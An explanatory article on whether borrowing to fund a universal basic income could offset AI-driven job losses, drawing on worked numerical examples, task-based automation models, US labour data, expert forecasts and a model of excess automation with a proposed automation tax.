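# Deficit-funded basic income and job losses from AI: what economic models and pilots show

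## What would it mean for borrowed money to offset jobs lost to AI?

A universal basic income (UBI) is a regular cash payment to every person, or to every adult, with no work requirement and no means test. The Basic Income Earth Network, an international charity devoted to the idea, adds that the money goes to individuals rather than households. City AM's *Sorry Elon, universal basic income won’t solve the AI jobs apocalypse* traces the idea back through Thomas Paine to Thomas More. The Swiss voted on a national scheme in 2016.

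AI has created a new argument for basic income. Most working-age adults live on wages. If firms can use AI to produce as much as before with fewer people, some of those adults will lose their income even though the economy can still produce as much as before, or more. Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Musk’s fantasy for a future where work is optional* that Jason Stockwood, Britain's investment minister, spoke in January 2026 of "some sort of UBI" to ease the decline of industries that AI wipes out. Stockwood had earlier suggested a tax on technology companies to pay for it.

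A government could also fund a UBI through a deficit, which means borrowing the money by selling bonds, with no matching tax rise or spending cut at the time. Payments can then start before anyone has decided who will eventually bear the cost.

Offsetting job losses can mean replacing the incomes of the people who lost their jobs, restoring total spending in the economy, or restoring the jobs themselves. A policy can achieve one of these and fail at another, and advocates do not always say which they want. For example, Knight (2026), in *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*, reports that AI executives see a need for basic income to maintain demand and political stability, which is a different purpose from fully replacing a laid-off worker's lost income.

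### A hundred adults and six lost jobs

Take an economy of 100 adults. Sixty have jobs that pay $60,000 a year. The other 40 are retired, studying, caring for relatives or otherwise without a wage. AI then takes over the work of six employees, and their employers let them go, so that lost wages come to $360,000 a year. The government responds with a UBI of $12,000 a year for every adult, all of it borrowed, at a cost of $1.2 million. Leaving aside pensions, existing benefits, taxes and income from capital, the result looks like this:

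| | Adults | Wage before | Wage after | UBI | Wage plus UBI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep their jobs | 54 | $60,000 | $60,000 | $12,000 | $72,000 |
| Lose their jobs | 6 | $60,000 | $0 | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| Had no job before | 40 | $0 | $0 | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| Whole group | 100 | $3.6 million | $3.24 million | $1.2 million | $4.44 million |

The government has spent $1.2 million, more than three times the lost wages, but only $72,000 of it (6%) goes to the six people who lost their jobs. Wages and UBI together now exceed the old wage bill by $840,000, yet each of the six has recovered only a fifth of their old pay and is still $48,000 a year worse off. Each also remains $60,000 behind the colleagues who kept their jobs, because those colleagues received the payment too.

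To replace the lost pay in full through a universal payment, the government would have to send everybody $60,000, or $6 million in all. Sending the same amount only to the six who lost their jobs would cost $360,000. The smaller universal payment compares better as more people lose work, because its total cost stays fixed while lost wages rise. The two amounts are equal when 20 of the 60 workers have lost their jobs, though each of the 20 still gets back only a fifth of what they earned.

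The $1.2 million is the gross cost, the sum of all the payments. The net cost is the gross cost minus the taxes that recipients pay towards the scheme and any benefits it replaces. If the government later taxed each of the 54 remaining workers an extra $12,000, the tax would cancel out their payments. The government would take back $648,000, and the net cost would fall to $552,000.

Critics tend to quote the gross cost of a UBI. Writing in *Debatable* for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Bourne (2026) puts the cost of giving every American $1,000 a month at $3.7 trillion a year. That figure overstates the burden of a tax-funded UBI, because much of the money comes straight back in taxes. With a deficit-funded UBI, no one pays extra tax to fund the payments while the borrowing lasts, so the net cost stays close to the gross cost unless the scheme replaces large existing benefits.

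### What happens to spending

Aggregate demand is total spending on an economy's goods and services. Mureithi (2026), in *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too*, describes the usual worry that households with less income spend less, so businesses lose customers even as their capacity to produce goes up.

Suppose the economy's total income before the layoffs was $6 million, of which $3.6 million was wages and $2.4 million was profit, rent and other income from capital. The labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers, was therefore 60%. If AI keeps output unchanged, the $360,000 that the six laid-off workers used to earn goes to the owners of capital, and the labour share falls to 54%.

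How far spending falls depends on what those owners do with their gain. In the worst case, the six workers used to spend every dollar they earned and the owners spend none of the extra, so demand falls by the full $360,000. The UBI offsets that loss if recipients spend 30 cents of each dollar they receive. If they spend 50 cents, the payments add $600,000 and demand ends up $240,000 higher than before the job losses, even though the UBI replaces only a fifth of the displaced workers' pay. These figures count only the first round of spending, and the shopkeepers who receive the money will spend some of it too.

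Whether borrowed money does any good depends on how far actual output falls short of potential output, which is the most the economy can produce without rising inflation. This gap is called slack. Similarly, a restaurant can serve more diners at today's prices only if it has empty tables.

The six unemployed people count as slack only if some firm could profitably employ them to produce things that buyers want. If AI has made their skills redundant, an economy can have idle people and very little slack. An economy can also have plenty of unused capacity, nearly all of it in machines, if AI raises potential output enough.

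### What happens to jobs

Restoring the lost spending protects the 54 remaining jobs. Without it, firms would sell less and might lay off more people for lack of customers. It does not bring back the six lost jobs, since employers were already producing the old output without them.

To rehire the six at $60,000 each, firms would have to find a use for $360,000 of additional labour. If 54 cents of every dollar of new output went to wages, as it does on average, output would have to rise about $667,000 above its old level, far more than the $240,000 of excess demand in the case above. The 54-cent figure is probably too high, because a firm that has just replaced people with AI may well use AI to serve its new customers.

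Other policies would fail on different measures. If the government hired the six workers as care assistants at $30,000 each, it would restore every lost job for $180,000 but leave them on half their old pay. If it instead paid each of them $60,000 to stay at home, it would fully replace their income but restore no jobs. A good result on one measure is therefore weak evidence about the others, and anyone who claims that UBI "works" against AI unemployment needs to specify the measure.

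### What Musk, Altman and Amodei have proposed

Much of the public argument follows the statements of three technology executives who run companies that stand to profit from AI. Mureithi warns that a guaranteed payment could become a convenient way to get the public to accept the disruption while ownership of the technology stays concentrated. None of the three executives calls for borrowing in the statements below, although one of their companies has endorsed it for a particular case.

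On 17 April 2026 Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, wrote on X that "Universal HIGH INCOME via checks issued by the Federal government" was the best way to deal with unemployment caused by AI. The Washington Times (2026) described this as payments to Americans displaced by AI. But Musk wrote "universal", which in the example above would mean a hundred cheques instead of six.

Musk gave no amount in the post and mentioned neither taxes nor bonds. He came closest to discussing financing in a second sentence, quoted in Fox Business' *Elon Musk backs 'universal high income' to combat AI job losses*, which said there would be no inflation because output would grow "far in excess of the increase in the money supply". This suggests he had newly created money in mind, though he did not say so. Kanchwala's *'Most Likely Outcome Is An Age Of Abundance'* reports that in September, after an AI summit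 at the White House, Musk repeated the promise of universal high income but also said that jobs would evolve rather than disappear. If he is right about jobs, borrowed money would have far fewer losses to offset.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has moved from favouring cash towards favouring ownership. He helped finance a series of basic-income experiments that began in 2020. But in *Sam Altman on Where AI Models Go Next, with Nicholas Thompson* (2026), a podcast interview of 29 April with the chief executive of The Atlantic, he said that he no longer believed in UBI as much as he once had. The newsletter writer Weeks quotes him as saying that a fixed payment "does not get at what we're really going to need". He now prefers "collective ownership that could be in compute or in equities or something else" (compute is the processing power that runs AI models). According to Rajan's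 *On UBI, UBW, and UEW* (2026), he also told the podcaster Theo Von that he wants people to hold "an ownership share in whatever the AI creates".

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), a set of ideas from 6 April that the company calls "intentionally early and exploratory", includes a public wealth fund for citizens. According to The Decoder, the fund would pay proceeds from AI growth directly to them, and the paper also recommends higher capital gains taxes for top earners and corporate taxes on AI earnings. By July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was suggesting that leading AI companies hand over 5% of their equity, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026). Donated shares would require no borrowing, but the amount a displaced worker received would depend on what the assets paid and would not be guaranteed.

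In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, considers the case in which AI "permanently drives down the demand for labor" (covered by Axios in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 10 June 2026). Governments would then probably need "long-term income support for a significant fraction of the labor force". He names UBI as one possible mechanism and suggests paying for it with "taxes on relevant companies or raising the capital gains tax", but does not mention borrowing. Because only part of the labour force would need this support, his argument supports a targeted payment at least as well as a universal one.

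His company's *Economic Policy Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), released alongside the essay, calls deficit-financed income support "textbook countercyclical policy" when unemployment rises fast and far. In such a slump, the government borrows so that people can keep spending, and stops as hiring recovers. For a lasting fall in demand for labour, the company wants "fiscally sustainable" support backed by new sources of tax revenue. It also distinguishes the meanings of "offset" more clearly than most, separating measures that support income and demand from measures that move people into work, and considers neither enough alone.

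Anthropic's endorsement of borrowing does not extend to a deficit-funded UBI. The company sorts its proposals by the unemployment rate. In the example, six layoffs among 60 workers would bring that rate to 10% if nobody had been looking for work beforehand. At about that level, Anthropic recommends longer unemployment insurance and help with retraining. It lists UBI only as a candidate for unemployment above any historical peak, and says it is not yet ready to advocate specific policies for that case.

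It soon matters whether the job losses come from a slump or are lasting, because the debt grows with each year of payments. In the example of a hundred adults, one year of deficit-funded UBI adds $1.2 million of debt, a fifth of the economy's annual income. After five years the debt is $6 million before interest, equal to the economy's entire annual income if that income has not grown.

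## How do economists model AI replacing workers, and has it begun?

Whether job losses from AI are temporary or lasting depends on how much work is left for people as machines improve. Economists usually study this with task-based models, which treat production as a list of tasks instead of a set of jobs. For example, software may take over checking invoices from an accountant but not reassuring clients. Joseph Zeira published an early model of this kind in 1998, and much of the work on AI builds on a later version by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo.

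When a machine takes over a task, the people who did it lose that work. This is the displacement effect, and it pushes wages down. But firms automate because it lowers their costs, so output rises and the tasks that still need people become more valuable. This productivity effect pushes wages up. Workers as a group gain only if the productivity effect outweighs the displacement effect.

New tasks for people also appear over time, such as managing websites, which nobody did for a living in 1980. This is called the reinstatement effect. In the model in *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019), it always raises both the demand for labour and the labour share. The paper also uses industry data from before ChatGPT to explain why employment had grown more slowly over the previous three decades. It finds that displacement had sped up, especially in manufacturing, while reinstatement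 had weakened and productivity growth had slowed.

### How automation can raise wages and then cut them

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, give a compact version of the model. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can perform every task a human can. At any given time, machines can do a share Φ (phi) of all tasks and people must do the rest. As long as labour is scarce, total output is

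$$Y = A\left[\Phi\left(\frac{K}{\Phi}\right)^{-\rho} + (1-\Phi)\left(\frac{L}{1-\Phi}\right)^{-\rho}\right]^{-1/\rho}$$

Here *K* is the stock of capital (machines, computers and buildings), *L* is the amount of labour and *A* is general productivity. The exponent ρ (rho) is 1/σ − 1, where σ (sigma), the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Korinek and Suh assume that σ is below 1, so tasks mostly complement each other. For example, a hospital that can read twice as many scans still needs someone to treat the patients.

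With σ at 0.5, the value in their simulations, ρ is 1 and the formula becomes much simpler:

$$Y = \frac{A}{\Phi^2/K + (1-\Phi)^2/L}$$

The wage is the extra output from one more unit of labour. If *A* is 1, it equals the square of *Y*(1 − Φ)/*L*. Suppose the economy has four units of capital and one of labour, and neither amount changes:

| Share of tasks automated | Output | Wage | Labour share |
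|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 20% | 1.54 | 1.51 | 98% |
| 40% | 2.50 | 2.25 | 90% |
| 50% | 3.20 | 2.56 | 80% |
| 60% | 4.00 | 2.56 | 64% |
| 70% | 4.71 | 1.99 | 42% |
| 80% | 5.00 | 1.00 | 20% |

The wage peaks at about 2.62, when machines do 55% of the tasks. Output keeps rising after that, but workers get less of it. As the share of tasks done by machines rises from 60% to 70%, output rises by 18% and the wage falls by 22%.

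The turning point comes from how capital and labour are spread across tasks. At 40% automation, four units of capital cover 0.4 of the tasks, which is ten units of capital per unit of tasks, compared with only 1.7 for labour. Automating one more task therefore raises output a lot. At 70%, capital is down to 5.7 units per unit of tasks, and labour is up to 3.3 because workers are crowded into the few tasks that remain. Automating another task then adds little output and crowds workers further. At 80%, both are at five, so labour is no longer scarcer than capital and a unit of each earns the same.

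The fall is much steeper in another case Korinek and Suh work through, with ten units of capital and σ at 0.2, which makes tasks harder to substitute for one another. Wages rise until machines do roughly 80% of the tasks, then drop by about 85%. A long period of rising wages is therefore poor evidence that the next round of automation will be harmless.

More capital can keep automation from lowering the wage. If capital had grown from four units to five while automation rose from 60% to 70%, the wage would have stayed almost unchanged, at 2.55. Korinek and Suh describe this as a race between automation and capital accumulation.

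They are less hopeful about new tasks. They break down prompt engineering, an apparent example of reinstatement, into tasks people did before chatbots existed: deciding what output is wanted, drafting a request, reading the result and judging whether to try again. If AI learns every such small task, it can also do the new jobs that combine them, and reinstatement stops protecting workers.

### Lower pay or unemployment?

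Nobody in the table is unemployed, even at 80% automation. In the model, wages fall until firms want to hire every available worker, so displacement lowers pay but not employment.

This matters for basic income because a universal payment suits a loss that everyone shares much better than one that falls on a few. In the earlier example of a hundred adults, six of the 60 employees bore the whole loss, and the UBI replaced only a fifth of what each of them lost. If lower pay had spread the same loss across all 60, they would all still be working, for $54,000 a year rather than $60,000, and the UBI would be twice what each of them lost.

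To produce unemployment in a model, economists have to add something that stops pay from adjusting or people from moving to other work. Wages may not fall because contracts fix them, the law sets a minimum, or employers fear that a pay cut would drive away their best staff. Finding a job takes time, particularly for people whose skills have just lost their value. Most people also have a lowest wage they will accept, which depends on their savings and the income they could get without working. Those who turn down lower pay may stop looking for work, which removes them from the official unemployment count.

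Sticky wages can have a large effect. If automation rises from 60% to 70%, as in the table, but pay stays at 2.56, firms will employ only about 80% of the workforce. Output still grows, from 4.00 to 4.25, but it would have reached 4.71 if pay had fallen and everyone had kept working. The total wage bill is nearly the same in both cases (2.04 with sticky pay, 1.99 with flexible pay), but with sticky pay the loss falls on the fifth of workers left without jobs.

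Even this version assumes that firms can sell everything they produce, which may not hold if enough laid-off workers cut their spending.

### What happens to wages under AGI

Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios. In each, machines do about 61% of tasks at the start and the labour share is 66%.

| Scenario | Tasks left to people | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Shrink by 1% a year but never run out | Rise roughly in line with output, which grows about 2% a year |
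| Baseline AGI | None after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | None after 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many go quickly, but a long tail remains | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

With their starting values, the formula gives a wage of about 1.4 units of output, which falls by nearly two thirds, to 0.5, after the collapse. In the baseline AGI scenario, the economy then grows by 18% a year while the wage stays flat, so the labour share falls towards zero.

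Korinek and Suh took the periods of 20 and 5 years from the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, not from economic data. In May 2023, Hinton gave a range of 5 to 20 years for the arrival of AGI. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages collapse once machines can do every human task, no matter how much households save and invest.

If the list of tasks never runs out, whether wages collapse depends on the speed of automation. With the model's parameter values and a constant savings rate, wages would collapse only if the tasks left to people shrank by more than 18% every year. The business-as-usual rate is 1%.

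Two of their extensions change the results. The first adds a resource in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, which limits how much capital the economy can accumulate. If that resource earns 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual, and labour stops being scarce after 25. In the second, society reserves some jobs for humans, such as those of priests and judges. Enough of these jobs could keep wages growing even after AI can do everything.

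Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, also assumes that AGI can eventually do all work, given enough compute, but not that it will. He separates bottleneck work, which the economy must expand to keep growing, from supplementary work, which it can leave at a fixed level. He suggests that producing energy and advancing science are likely bottlenecks, while hospitality and the arts may be supplementary. As compute grows, AI takes on all the bottleneck work. People may keep some of the supplementary work, because the compute needed to replace them is more useful elsewhere.

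This kind of job is safe only while the worker costs less than the compute needed to do the same work. If $50,000 of compute could do a year of a therapist's work, replacing a therapist who charged more than that would save money. Wages in Restrepo's model therefore stay positive but stop rising with the economy. Nearly all the growth goes to the owners of the compute, and labour's share of income falls to zero.

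Any estimate of how far off that limit is relies on very rough numbers. Restrepo puts the human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second, or roughly 10²⁶ to 10²⁸ for eight billion people, and cites a 2023 estimate of 10²¹ for all the world's computers. By this measure, computing power would have to grow at least 80,000-fold to match humanity's brainpower, and labour could still earn up to half of all income at that point. The limit would arrive sooner if AI could do people's work with less computing than a brain uses.

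Restrepo also proves that total wages under AGI are at least as high as they were before it, which seems to contradict Korinek and Suh. He argues that a group of workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to. In a competitive economy, workers who choose not to do this must be earning at least as much outside the zone.

The two results compare AGI with different starting points. Restrepo starts from an economy with no compute. Korinek and Suh start from one that has already automated most tasks, where people earn a premium for doing what machines cannot. In the worked example, the wage at 80% automation is the same as at 0%, which is consistent with Restrepo's result, but 61% lower than at 60%. Present-day workers already have computers and may well be earning such a premium, so Restrepo's proof is of limited reassurance to them. It also applies only to workers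 as a whole, who can gain in total while many individuals lose. And it weakens if AI competes with people for other scarce resources, such as land and energy.

Restrepo finds that the transition depends on what limits automation. If compute is scarce, change is gradual and total wages rise throughout. If compute is plentiful but the right algorithm is missing, firms automate each task as soon as someone works out how. Employment in that task drops at once, and people with no other tasks to move to take a sudden pay cut. Borrowing suits sudden losses better than gradual ones, because a new tax takes time to design and collect. For the long run, Restrepo suggests a universal income or treating compute as a public resource whose returns everyone shares.

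### What the US jobs figures show

Both papers describe economies in which firms use AI wherever it is profitable. In practice, a firm may need years to reorganise around a new technology, so what AI can do is a poor guide to how many workers it has replaced.

US hiring is weak, but AI has not brought mass unemployment. In November 2026, the unemployment rate was 4.0% and the number of jobs fell by 6,000, a change small enough that the Bureau of Labor Statistics described employment as essentially unchanged (Newsroom America, *US Payrolls Essentially Unchanged in November, Jobless Rate Holds at 4.0%*, 2026). Economists had expected about 90,000 new jobs, and revisions cut another 78,000 from the September and October figures (PBS News, *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*, 2026).

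The low unemployment rate is weak evidence of a healthy job market. It fell in November because people left the labour force, which shrank by about 178,000 that month and by 1 million over the year (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). The participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, slipped to 61.8%.

AI is not the obvious cause of weak job growth. In Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), the economist Dean Baker points out that net immigration is close to zero, so the economy needs few new jobs to keep unemployment steady. He says the recent average of 47,000 a month is enough by most estimates. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics, whom Rainey quotes, goes further, calling the economy "at or very near full employment". If he is right, the economy has little spare capacity for deficit-funded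 spending to put to use.

In a flexible-wage model, the harm to workers would appear as lower pay, so pay deserves as much attention as unemployment. Hourly wages rose by 3% over the year while prices rose by 3.7%, so an hour's work bought slightly less. This could reflect a falling labour share, but it also happens when pay lags behind ordinary inflation. For now, AI is also creating some jobs. Rainey credits AI investment with helping manufacturers add 13,000 jobs in November.

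### Young workers in exposed occupations

If AI has begun to displace workers, job losses may appear in particular groups before they appear in national totals. Researchers have focused most on young people in "exposed" occupations, those with many tasks that AI could do. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reviews the main studies up to early 2026.

In the best-known study, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) found a 13% relative decline in employment among US workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Older workers were largely unaffected. Wages in the exposed jobs rose, which does not fit a model where pay falls until everyone has work. A model with sticky wages, where firms keep their experienced staff and hire fewer beginners, fits better.

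However, exposure measures what AI could do, not whether an employer has adopted it. Using data on adoption in Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline among young workers there, but it was not strongly linked to whether a firm had adopted generative AI. Something else may have affected the same occupations at the same time, such as a change in demand for what they produce. Gimbel and colleagues found that the mix of occupations across the whole US workforce had stayed broadly stable.

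The Danish result is the strongest reason for doubt, because it tests the step that the US study has to assume. But it does not rule out an effect of AI, since firms may hire less because they expect AI to do the work soon, and comparing adopters with non-adopters would miss that.

### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

The most widely quoted figures come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off employees find new jobs and counts announced job cuts. US employers announced 75,321 cuts in November 2026, up 71% from October, according to Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*. Employers attributed 20,992 of them to AI, more than 16 times as many as in October, according to *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), in the Chinese financial outlet 中财网. The article puts the total attributed to AI from January to November at 142,393, up 160% on the year before.

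Total announced cuts, by contrast, fell by 41% over the same eleven months, to 692,510. Cuts for reasons other than AI roughly halved, so employers were blaming AI for a larger share of the total.

These counts are weak evidence of displacement. They record planned cuts, some spread over years. Procter & Gamble, for example, intends to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Employers also choose which reason to give, and investors may prefer to hear about automation than about poor sales. A jump from about 1,300 cuts to almost 21,000 in one month reflects the timing of a few large announcements more than any change in what AI can do. Challenger and the labour-data company Lightcast sensibly suggest checking whether the employer's plan names the work that AI will change (Human Resources Director, *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts*, 2026).

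The counts can also understate the effect, since a company that stops replacing people who leave has no cuts to announce. Even if AI caused every cut blamed on it in 2026, those cuts would equal less than 0.1% of the US labour force. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, says in Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) that consumer-goods makers and insurers are now citing AI, "not just technology companies".

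### What economists expect

Karger and colleagues asked 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions and 401 members of the public to forecast the US economy if AI progress by 2030 were slow, moderate or rapid. The scenarios described only AI's capabilities, and respondents knew that regulation or the difficulty of fitting AI into a business might delay its use.

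In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do now. Economists gave this a 14% chance on average. They gave a 47% chance to the moderate scenario, in which AI can do almost any freelance programming job that would take an experienced person five days.

Their economic forecasts are much more modest than those descriptions suggest. Even with rapid AI progress, the median economist expects growth of only 3.5% a year around 2050, compared with 2.5% when no particular scenario is assumed. In Korinek and Suh's baseline AGI scenario, the economy grows five times as fast. The economists expect firms to adopt AI slowly and unevenly, and power and chips to be in short supply. Several also noted that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth.

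In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, economists expect labour force participation to fall from 62.6% in 2025 to 59.1% in 2030 and 55% in 2050 if AI progresses rapidly. They attribute about half of the long-run fall, or roughly 10 million jobs, to AI. Most of the rest reflects an ageing population. They are far from certain about 2050, with a typical 80% range of 45.5% to 61%.

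Participation was 61.8% in November 2026, 0.8 percentage points below that 2025 baseline. This roughly matches the rapid scenario, which implies a fall of about 0.7 points a year up to 2030. But retirement and low immigration could easily explain the decline, and a year or so of data is too little to separate their effects from AI's.

Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts to take the survey, but the final sample included only 121. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers reweighted the results to correct for this. The survey closed in February 2026, so the forecasts don't reflect AI progress since then.

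Experts' long-run forecasts differed mainly because they disagreed about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, rather than how soon it would arrive. More impressive AI systems alone will therefore not settle the argument, but evidence on how firms use them might.

The same economists expect a UBI to lower participation by 2 percentage points, the only substantial fall they predicted for any of the survey's six policies. Just over 37% of them support a UBI, compared with 48% of the public.

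Unemployment in their rapid scenario reaches only 6%, because most of the people who lose work leave the labour force and are no longer counted as unemployed. In 2025 Amodei suggested that AI might push the rate to between 10% and 20% within five years. Anthropic's proposals are tied to the unemployment rate, so if the economists are right, AI could eliminate 10 million jobs without bringing unemployment near the level at which Anthropic would consider a basic income.

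## Could job losses leave firms short of customers?

The task-based models above leave out a possible spiral, in which laid-off workers spend less, firms lose sales and more layoffs follow.

The best-known version of this argument is *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), which the investment research firm Citrini Research developed with Alap Shah, a fund manager. It takes the form of a memo from June 2028, when US unemployment has reached 10.2% and the S&P 500 share index has fallen 38% from its peak. In the scenario, companies replace office workers with AI and spend the savings on more AI, which lets them replace more workers. Output keeps growing, but this "Ghost GDP" never reaches consumers, and the spiral has "no natural brake".

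The firm labelled the memo "a scenario, not a prediction". It still fuelled a stock market selloff, according to Bloomberg's *Citrini Report Author Maps Out Playbook for Dealing With AI* (2026), and Shah called for a tax on windfall gains from AI to cushion the job losses. The scenario puts the worst damage in 2027 and 2028, so low US unemployment in late 2026 does not refute it.

### Why firms might automate too much

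*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) cites Shah's scenario and explains why a firm might keep laying people off even if it could see its market shrinking. Each firm keeps all the money it saves by replacing a worker, but it shares the lost sales with its competitors.

Their model has *N* identical firms in one industry. Each job pays a wage *w*, and AI could do it for *c*, so automating it saves *s* = *w* − *c*. The laid-off worker recovers a share η (eta) of the lost pay from a new job, benefits or other sources. Workers spend a share λ (lambda) of their income on the industry's products, and the firms' owners spend nothing on them. Each automated job therefore costs the industry as a whole this much in lost sales:

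$$\ell = \lambda(1-\eta)w$$

Firms automate the easiest jobs first. Once a firm has automated a share α (alpha) of its jobs, fitting AI to the next one costs an extra *k*α. All the firms charge the same price and split total sales equally, so each bears only ℓ/*N* of the sales that its own layoff destroys. It keeps automating until the saving only just covers both costs, when *s* = ℓ/*N* + *k*α. Rearranging gives the share of jobs it automates:

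$$\alpha_{\text{private}} = \frac{s-\ell/N}{k}$$

If the firms chose together, to maximise their combined profit, they would count all of the lost sales:

$$\alpha_{\text{joint}} = \frac{s-\ell}{k}$$

The gap between the two is the excess automation:

$$\alpha_{\text{private}}-\alpha_{\text{joint}} = \frac{\ell\,(1-1/N)}{k}$$

These formulas apply when both shares fall between 0% and 100%. A monopolist bears all the lost sales itself, so its gap is zero. The gap widens with each extra competitor, so the problem would be worst in industries with many competing firms and mildest where one company dominates.

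Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas illustrate this with a wage of 1, an AI cost of 0.3, λ of 0.5, η of 0.3 and *k* of 1. Automating a job then saves 0.7 and destroys 0.35 of sales. With a very large number of firms, ℓ/*N* is close to zero, so each firm automates 70% of its jobs. Together they would earn most by automating 35%. The formulas also give the effect on incomes and profits, here per original job:

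| | Jobs automated | Workers' income | Saving after costs of fitting AI | Lost sales | Change in profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No automation | 0% | 1.000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Firms choose together | 35% | 0.755 | 0.184 | 0.123 | +0.061 |
| Many firms compete | 70% | 0.510 | 0.245 | 0.245 | 0 |

With these numbers, firms replace most of their staff and workers lose about half their income, yet competition leaves profits no higher than they would be without AI.

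A firm that automated only 35% while its rivals automated 70% would do worse, because it would save only 0.184 and still lose 0.245 in sales. Automating 70% is each firm's best choice whatever the others do, so an agreement among firms to automate less would not last.

More productive AI widens the gap because each firm then also automates to take sales from its rivals, and those efforts cancel out. But this result is in dollar terms. Prices fall as output rises, so each dollar buys more, and people could still be better off overall.

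### What a basic income would change

In this model, a UBI adds the same amount to the industry's sales however many people firms lay off. If it adds 0.2 per original job, profit rises by 0.2 in every row of the table, and a firm still earns more at 70% than at 35%. The UBI raises living standards and profits, but it leaves the gap unchanged and saves no jobs.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas assume that the UBI comes out of general revenue. Borrowing fits this assumption better than a tax, which would reduce people's spending. A UBI funded by a tax on wages would narrow the gap a little, while a deficit-funded one would not, because people who lose their jobs also stop paying the tax. A 20% tax, for example, would make the drop in take-home pay, and the lost sales, 20% smaller.

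Support that people receive only if they lose their jobs, such as wage insurance, raises η. If it raised η from 0.3 to 0.65, each layoff would reduce sales by half as much, and the gap would shrink from 35 percentage points to 17.5.

Targeted support makes layoffs less harmful to everyone else but does not prevent them. With many firms, the private rate stays at 70%, and the gap narrows because the jointly best rate rises to 52.5%. With only a few firms, layoffs would rise slightly, since each firm would lose fewer sales by automating. If displaced workers recovered all of their lost income, the gap would disappear, and 70% would be the best rate for the firms as a group.

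### The automation tax

To prevent the excess layoffs, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas favour a tax on each automated job, equal to the sales that a firm's decision costs its rivals:

$$\tau = \ell\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)$$

Economists call this a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou, who proposed charging people for the harm they do to others. In the example, the tax is 0.35 when there are many firms. This halves the saving from automation, and firms stop automating at 35%.

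For a job that pays $60,000 a year and that AI could do for $18,000, the tax would be $21,000 a year. If all 60 jobs in the earlier example of a hundred adults were like this, firms would automate 21 of them instead of 42. The tax would raise $441,000 a year, a little over a third of the cost of the $12,000 UBI. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas would rather spend the money on displaced workers, through payments or retraining. As more of these workers recovered their old income, the tax could fall.

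An ordinary profits tax would not work in the model because it takes the same percentage of profit whatever a firm does, so the most profitable choice stays the same. Giving workers shares in their firms, which is close to the ownership Altman now prefers to UBI, helps only slightly. With seven firms, giving workers all the profits would cut the gap from 30 points to about 26.

To tax automation, a government would have to measure how many jobs each firm had automated, which is hard when software takes over parts of many jobs. Firms could also automate in countries without the tax. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest international coordination or border charges like those some governments use in carbon policy.

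### Does a real UBI change behaviour?

Scott Santens, who campaigns for basic income, objects in Forward Future's *Economists just proved UBI can't stop AI layoffs* that the UBI result restates the assumption that UBI is a constant, which cannot affect behaviour and therefore cannot affect layoffs. He argues that a dependable income would let people retrain, start businesses or hold out for a better job, all of which would raise η.

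He is right about the assumption, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas write that the result is not "a verdict on all UBI designs". But one of his examples would lower η at first, because someone who holds out for a better job earns nothing in the meantime. And if UBI did raise η, it would, like targeted support, make layoffs less damaging but not less common. This would suit Santens, who wants automation to go as fast as it safely can, but not someone who supports UBI to protect jobs.

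His other objection is that the model treats human and AI products as identical. People with a secure income from UBI might pay extra for live music or handmade goods, which would directly raise demand for human work and could save some jobs. He doesn't estimate how much demand would rise.

Santens also argues against choosing between UBI and an automation tax, because the tax could pay for the UBI. The paper similarly calls the two complements. Both arguments rely on a tax, so neither supports funding UBI by borrowing.

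### What the model leaves out

The basic model fixes wages, covers one industry and assumes that owners buy none of that industry's products. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax the assumptions about wages and owners' spending and still find too much automation.

If wages fall as layoffs rise, firms save less by replacing workers. If the wage settles at 0.8, for example, competing firms automate 50% of jobs instead of 70%. But workers' total income is 0.52, almost the same as the 0.51 in the table, so the jobs saved add little to workers' spending.

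Letting owners spend part of their profits does not close the gap either. When many firms compete, profits in the example end up no higher than before, so owners have nothing extra to spend.

The model's restriction to a single industry matters more. In the bottom row of the table, firms pay 0.21 per original job for AI and another 0.245 to integrate it. So much of the money saved on wages goes to these suppliers that almost none becomes profit. The model leaves out what happens to that 0.455 after the suppliers receive it.

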